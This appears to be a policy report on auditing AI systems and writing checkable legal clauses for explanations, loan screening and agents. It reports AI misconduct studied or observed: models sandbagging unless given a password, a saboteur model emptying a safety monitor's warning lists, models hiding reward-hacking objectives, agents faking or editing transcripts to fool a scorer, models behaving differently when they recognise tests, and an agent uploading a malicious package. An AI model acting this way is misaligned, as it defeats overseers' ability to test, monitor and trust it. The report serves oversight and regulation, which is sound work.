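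Goel and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy to a few features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, which kept parts of the network from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. They describe this work as preliminary, but an auditor with the weights could repeat the experiment without understanding the rest of the network.

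An intervention can also change the result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activation associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

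Such interventions have side effects, so 8% may not be the model's true rate. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered activations to make models more honest, and the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor should therefore ask what happens when researchers subtract an unrelated pattern of the same size instead. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the original intervention probably disturbed the model in general and revealed little about its response to tests.

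### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and not to reveal that this was its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could also use its weights and training data.

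This result fits the view that auditors need more than queries, but four teams are a small sample, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of repetition by giving the task to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data contributed most to its success. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

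These success rates may be higher than the agent would achieve in other cases, because the researchers also used this exercise to develop it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents with their translation tool could uncover a planted fault even without access to the training data, which companies may be reluctant to show outsiders.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end. The table gives some of the results.

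| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continued as plain text | Queries | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model wrote the user's next message | Queries | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the answer already filled in | Queries | 51.6% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

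In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. These set-ups don't need access to the weights, but they do need kinds of query that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a regulator that grants "query access" should specify which kinds it means.

The five tools that used internals helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Agents often ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead from a noisy one. In one case, a tool pointed directly to programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking its solutions. More capable agents might use the same tools better, so these results are only weak evidence that internals are unhelpful.

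Hiding an ability is harder to detect than most of these behaviours. In AISI's exercise, one team trained five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three decoys.

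The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the underperforming model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every underperforming model. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

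Auditors had an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work but did not train them to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for. An automated agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours, without examining their internals. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the worst transcripts were hard to spot among the rest.

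### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The later exercises provide some evidence about most of them.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Evidence from the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries | Enough to catch saboteurs that hid nothing, and gave the best results in AuditBench |
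| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Not tested separately |
| White-box | Weights, activations and permission to train the model | Training restored every hidden ability, while reading activations gave mixed results |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | A search of the training data was a key to finding the hidden objective |

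Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for auditors to understand it from queries alone. They also warn that filters can hide the model's own behaviour and that developers can tailor a model to known tests.

The exercises support that conclusion for behaviour that a model conceals. However, the extra access that helped most in the AISI exercise was permission to train the model, not access to its internals. In the hidden-objective exercise, the training data mattered as well as the internals. A regulator that could obtain only one of these kinds of access might do better to ask for permission to train, at least when it suspects that a model is hiding dangerous abilities.

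*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper also argues that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is now hard to defend, because models often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them.

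The main objection to white-box access is that somebody might steal the weights. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run any procedure on the model, including probes, interventions and further training, without being able to copy it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a more generous plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The plan is voluntary, and the company could withdraw it.

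### The model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read it without special tools, so it would be the easiest explanation to obtain if it were faithful.

One way to check whether a model explains its answers faithfully is to add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model answers B only when the hint is present, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, tests in 2025 found that reasoning models mentioned such hints only 25–39% of the time, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 25%.

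Newer results suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither result comes from repeating the hint test, so neither is directly comparable with the 25%. But a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down can also leave out more of what determined its answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

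The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of written reasoning. OpenAI's current monitor, which reads this reasoning, was not running at the time, but OpenAI says it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

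The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's. Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had examined its internals, and that this was partly because the tools for studying such an episode are still new. Without the model, nobody can find out how much those tools would have revealed. A duty to preserve any model involved in a serious incident would cost little and would let investigators apply better tools later.

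Written reasoning is more useful for detecting misconduct by a model than for ruling it out. One of Anthropic's saboteur models wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", which an auditor would want to investigate. If a transcript contains nothing suspicious, the model may have done nothing wrong or may have left out the relevant reasoning.

### A claim that an auditor could check

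The law could require a developer to make a narrow claim about its model's internals instead of giving a full explanation of them. The developer would name one property and a detector for it, and report how often the detector is wrong on examples where the answer is known. The developer would have to retest the detector after every model update.

Take unstated recognition of tests. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a detector catches 80% of known cases and wrongly flags 5% of other transcripts. If the detector flags 35% of a developer's safety tests, the auditor can estimate the true share r from

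0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.35

which gives r = 0.40. This is the missing number in the earlier calculation about models that recognise tests. If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure but behaves well in every test it recognises, the auditor should count only the other 1,800. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. The detector makes many mistakes, but because the auditor knows how many, it still improves the estimate.

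The hardest part would be finding known cases. Researchers can create them by planting a behaviour, but a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident. Detection also depends on how the behaviour is planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although the hidden behaviours were the same. The laboratory should therefore test a detector on several types of model and report the worst result as well as the average. It should also include decoys like AISI's, because a detector could otherwise achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every model.

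A probe needs retesting after further training because it is fitted to the activations of one version of a model, and training can change them. A developer might also use the detector's results in training, which could teach the model to avoid detection without removing the behaviour. The developer should have to disclose this, and the laboratory should keep some of its detectors secret.

### Whether internal methods will improve

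Some researchers expect to understand far more of these networks soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Because of that conclusion, they usually studied a second, simplified model in place of the original. When Cammarata revisited an old image model, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

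*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a study of language models. The study found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they fire. If the findings hold up, an auditor could inspect the network itself without having to trust a simplified copy. But Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

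Even a correct description of every neuron would not explain how millions of them combine to produce one action, and the proofs about circuits suggest that working this out can be intractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering a year before Anthropic's update. Nanda and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The break-ins of 2026 involved all three.

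Detectors seem more likely to improve than complete explanations, because researchers can measure a detector's errors and work to reduce them. A regulator could require a modest detection rate at first and raise it when independent tests show that developers can do better.

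## How to draft requirements that can be met and checked

A legislator might write, "The provider shall supply a faithful explanation of the model." A company could respond with the model's weights, a chart of SHAP values or a page the model wrote about itself. The clause does not specify what has to be true, how to test it or how often it may be wrong, so an auditor has no clear ground for rejecting any of these, and the company will probably choose whichever is cheapest and sounds best.

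Bordt and colleagues argue that legislators should discuss what they want explanations for, because other mechanisms often serve the purpose better. For example, a lender can let loan applicants correct errors by showing them the data it used, and an outcome test is a more direct way to prevent discrimination than an explanation.

### Five parts of a checkable clause

Suppose the aim is for refused applicants to receive true reasons. The table turns the vague duty into one that a lender can fail.

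| Part | What it settles | Clause for refusal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What has to be true | The reasons in each notice are the factors that contributed most, under a method the lender filed before using the model |
| Evidence | What the lender hands over | The application, the model version and the calculation for every refusal in the past four years |
| Verifier | Who checks, and with what access | An auditor appointed by the regulator, who can run the model on any application |
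| Permitted error | How often the claim may be false | In fewer than 2% of notices, with 95% confidence |
| Consequence | What happens after a failure | New decisions for the affected applicants, and no automated refusals until the lender passes another audit |

The permitted error rate determines how much work the audit takes. If the limit is 2%, the auditor can check a random sample of 149 notices and pass the lender if none are wrong. A lender with 2% of its notices wrong would fail this test about 95% of the time, while a lender with one wrong notice in a thousand would pass about 86% of the time. If the law allowed no errors, the auditor would have to check every notice, and one typing mistake could stop a lender's business.

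If a clause uses a numerical measure of faithfulness, the regulator should test the measure first. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a measure for explanations of a whole model. It turns the explanation into a curve for each input, adds up the curves, and checks how closely the total reproduces the model's outputs on new cases. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the outputs and LIME's about 54%. A clause could set a minimum score, but for some models no set of curves would reach it, because separate curves cannot show how inputs interact.

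Shanklin and colleagues also damaged explanations on purpose to test whether six measures of quality would detect the damage. One measure, infidelity, ranked the intact explanation above a scrambled one in only 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs usually rated the damaged version above the intact one. A company required to score well on one of these two measures could do so by making its explanations worse.

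### Evidence that is cheap to check

The company has the model, the data and the engineers, while the auditor usually has only a few weeks. The law should therefore require evidence that the auditor can check quickly, even if producing it takes a lot of work. For example, finding a counterfactual explanation can take a long search, but confirming it takes only one run of the model. A test plan that the company filed before the test is also quick to check, because the auditor only has to compare it with the results.

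Explanations can be very hard to check without further access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers the case where an auditor, or a group of applicants pooling their decision letters, has only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. Many explanations are meant to apply only to people very similar to the applicant, so testing one requires decisions about other people that similar. If one applicant in 100,000 is similar enough, a pool of 10,000 letters has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. When a model uses many inputs, the number of letters needed becomes impractical. The proof does not cover SHAP, which does not define a group of similar people.

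The clause lets the auditor run the model on invented applicants to avoid this problem. *XAudit* (2022) presents a more favorable view of explanations, finding that they can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs on average. But it leaves incorrect explanations, which an auditor most needs to catch, to future work.

### Who has to prove it

Audit evidence is often inconclusive. Suppose an auditor checks 60 notices and finds one wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%. The lender passes if the regulator has to prove that the rate is above 2%, but fails or pays for a larger sample if the lender has to prove that it is below 2%.

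The burden should fall on the company that chose the opaque model, because it gains from the model, could have chosen a simpler one, and controls the records. This rule also removes the incentive to lose records, because the auditor counts a refusal notice as wrong if the lender has deleted the version of the model used for that decision.

Companies have to be able to meet the requirements. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model will behave well on every possible input, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban on such models. A legislature that wants a ban should enact one openly, so that people can debate its drawbacks.

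### Prohibiting the use

In decision 2018-765 DC, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld a law that lets public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, but only if the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled the case. An authority therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, or on one whose workings it must keep secret. Anyone affected can appeal, and the official who decides the appeal must not rely on the algorithm alone.

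A neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not cover it, but the duty to explain in detail might still exclude it. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used almost the same words as the court and gave deep learning as an example of what it was meant to exclude. French rules also list what an authority must disclose. According to another Assemblée nationale amendment, the list includes the data and their sources, the operations performed, and the parameters and any weights applied to the person's case. An auditor can check a disclosure against a list like this much more easily than against a duty to be "meaningful".

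A ban could make decisions worse, because an overworked official whose reasoning nobody can inspect either may replace the algorithm. France addresses this by keeping its ban narrow, so officials can still use the algorithm as an aid. That approach seems right for public authorities, because people cannot take their tax or benefits case to a competitor. But it gives the authority a reason to add an official who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

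### Requiring a simple model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company selling a black box would have to confirm that no such model exists. A weaker version would only require the company to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

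Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 entries per person, and on data from one Florida county it was about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

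Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data.

Later comparisons give mixed results. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses loans from the Lending Club platform. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable and tests it on seven datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a large pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The complex model in three of the rows below is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The F1 score balances missed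 cases against false alarms.

| Data | Measure | Complex model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.669 | 0.674 (additive) |
| Average over real datasets (Selbæk and Hammer) | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.900 (additive) |
| One dataset in *XNNTab* | F1 | 0.716 | 0.701 (logistic regression) |
| Another dataset in *XNNTab* | F1 | 0.974 | 0.358 (logistic regression), 0.955 (XNNTab) |
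| Average over 55 datasets (*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models*) | Accuracy | About 83% | 82.9% (weighted average) |

A simple model therefore often performs only slightly worse but occasionally far worse, depending on which one is tried. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, which may have made the additive model look better by comparison. The weighted average is only partly transparent, because it shows how much each earlier case counted but not why the network considered the cases similar.

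An applicant needs to know what the model did in her case, but SHAP's curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's own outputs. Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin, because a predictor rebuilt from the curves scored 0.895, almost as good as the additive model. On their view, a company could keep the more accurate black box and lose little by explaining it. But that score measures how well the curves predict real outcomes rather than the black box's outputs.

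A mandate would need to set a margin for "equally well". With a margin of 0.01 AUROC, the law would forbid the black box for the Lending Club loans but allow it on Selbæk and Hammer's average. The law also cannot name one approved kind of simple model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a company should have to try several methods. The law would also have to define "interpretable".

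A mandate for interpretable rules could apply only to easy cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys that decided 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules, at an average decision cost 9.1% above XGBoost's. About two-thirds of that difference came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the system's two interpretable models supported a decision. A legislature could require simple rules when such models agree and allow a complex model, with more scrutiny, otherwise.

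For ordinary credit scoring, a mandate to use simple models seems reasonable and would disrupt less than lenders might fear, because logistic regression is still the default in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Suzuki and Wang accept that complete faithfulness may be achievable where people can tolerate a less capable model. But no simple model can repair a database or read a letter, so the mandate would be of little use for frontier models.

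### Human review or strict liability

A regulator could instead allow the opaque model within limits, such as a maximum loan size, and require a person to review its decisions. But reviewers may approve everything, as the Amsterdam court found Uber's staff had more or less done. To test for this, an auditor could slip 50 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work. If they caught fewer than 40, the law would treat the decisions as fully automated. Reviewing 100,000 applications would still take 50,000 hours at half an hour per file, the Austrian data protection authority's estimate.

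Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. The company can then decide how much to spend on understanding the system. This works well for break-ins by AI agents, which server logs can often prove, but victims of many other harms cannot prove a loss. A woman who is refused a car loan may never learn that the model made a mistake, and her loss may be too small to interest a lawyer. A fixed payment for each false notice would help, but somebody would still have to discover that the notice was false.

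### A draft for loan screening

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read each application, including bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and approve or refuse it. These clauses use the permitted error and sample size from the table of five parts.

1. With each refusal, the lender names up to four facts that contributed most and one change of facts that would have led to approval in at least 27 of 30 runs. An applicant who makes the change within six months, and misses no payment in the meantime, gets the loan. An applicant who disputes a fact gets a new decision from an employee who has not seen the model's answer.
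2. Every quarter, an auditor compares approval rates between groups. If an impact ratio is below 0.9 and the gap is statistically significant, the lender tests at least three alternatives. It adopts the one that narrows the gap most without adding more than one default per thousand loans.
3. The lender keeps the exact model, its instructions, every application and every answer for four years. Before each new version goes into use, the lender files its explanation method and a cryptographic commitment to the model.
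4. Once a year, a laboratory suppresses the model's internal signal for ethnicity in 1,000 applications, then suppresses an unrelated signal of the same size. If the first changes at least ten more decisions than the second, the lender investigates and reports the cause.
5. A lender that cannot produce the evidence for clauses 1 to 3 may use the model to approve applications but not to refuse them.

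Clause 1 requires facts because applicants can act on them. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) explains a text-based credit model by randomly deleting words and phrases and observing the effect. That can help an engineer, but an applicant told that the word "urgent" counted against her would mostly learn to avoid the word.

Where lenders may not ask about race, the auditor would have to rely on estimates of it to check clause 2 unless the law changed. The thresholds in clause 2 are political choices, but the company can at least see in advance what it has to achieve. A lender using an outside supplier's model would need a contract requiring that the model be kept for four years to meet clause 3. Failing clause 4 leads only to an investigation because a failure would be weak evidence of discrimination, since suppressing one signal can disturb others.

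On the first day, the auditor gets the full list of applications and checks that the number of refusals matches the number of letters sent. She draws 149 refusals with her own random numbers and confirms that the stored model matches the commitment. She then starts 30 runs of each application as the applicant sent it and 30 with the promised change, 8,940 runs in all. Meanwhile, she compares the facts in the letters with the applicants' documents. Recalculating the reasons for all 149 refusals with the eight-section method for documents would take about 763,000 runs, so she starts with five refusals and leaves the rest running over the following weeks.

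### A draft for an agent with outside access

Suppose a company sells an agent that repairs customers' databases. The agent runs on a frontier model, writes and runs programs, and can access the internet. The people most at risk may never have agreed to use it.

1. If the agent enters or changes a system without permission, its developer and the company running it are jointly liable for the damage, with a minimum payment of $10,000. They tell the owner within 72 hours of finding out and hand over the log. If the log is missing, the court presumes that the agent caused the damage. Both companies carry insurance.
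2. Before release, and after each change to the model, instructions or tools, an independent tester gives the agent 3,000 tasks drawn at random from a sealed collection. At least 300 have no permitted solution. After a single forbidden action, the agent may read outside systems but not change them until a new version passes.
3. A separate program blocks every outside action that is not on a written list and keeps a log that the agent cannot alter. A named employee approves each action that nobody could undo.
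4. A laboratory estimates how often the agent recognises a test without mentioning it, using a detector with known error rates. The tester adds enough tasks to leave 3,000 that the agent did not recognise.

If each task takes ten hours, 300 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish the 3,000 tasks in about four days. That is enough tasks to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the agent recognises 40% of the tests, clause 4 raises the number of tasks to 5,000. This amount of testing is feasible, though a developer might object to the cost.

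Clause 3 probably gives the most protection for the effort it requires. The blocking program is ordinary software, so engineers can read and test it without explaining the model. But the list has to name actions as well as addresses, because one that allowed all connections to PyPI would not have stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its malicious package. Employee approval works only if requests are rare, because someone who receives hundreds a day will soon stop reading them.

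The auditor first sets up a server that is not on the list of permitted servers and tries to reach it from inside the agent's environment. If the server receives a connection, the company has failed clause 3, and she can have the agent's outside access cut off the same day. Next, she gets the internet provider's record of outgoing connections and looks for 300 of them in the agent's log. If 1% of connections were missing from the log, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. She then checks that the version in use is the one that passed the tests, has staff stop the agent in the middle of a task, and watches for any program that keeps running.
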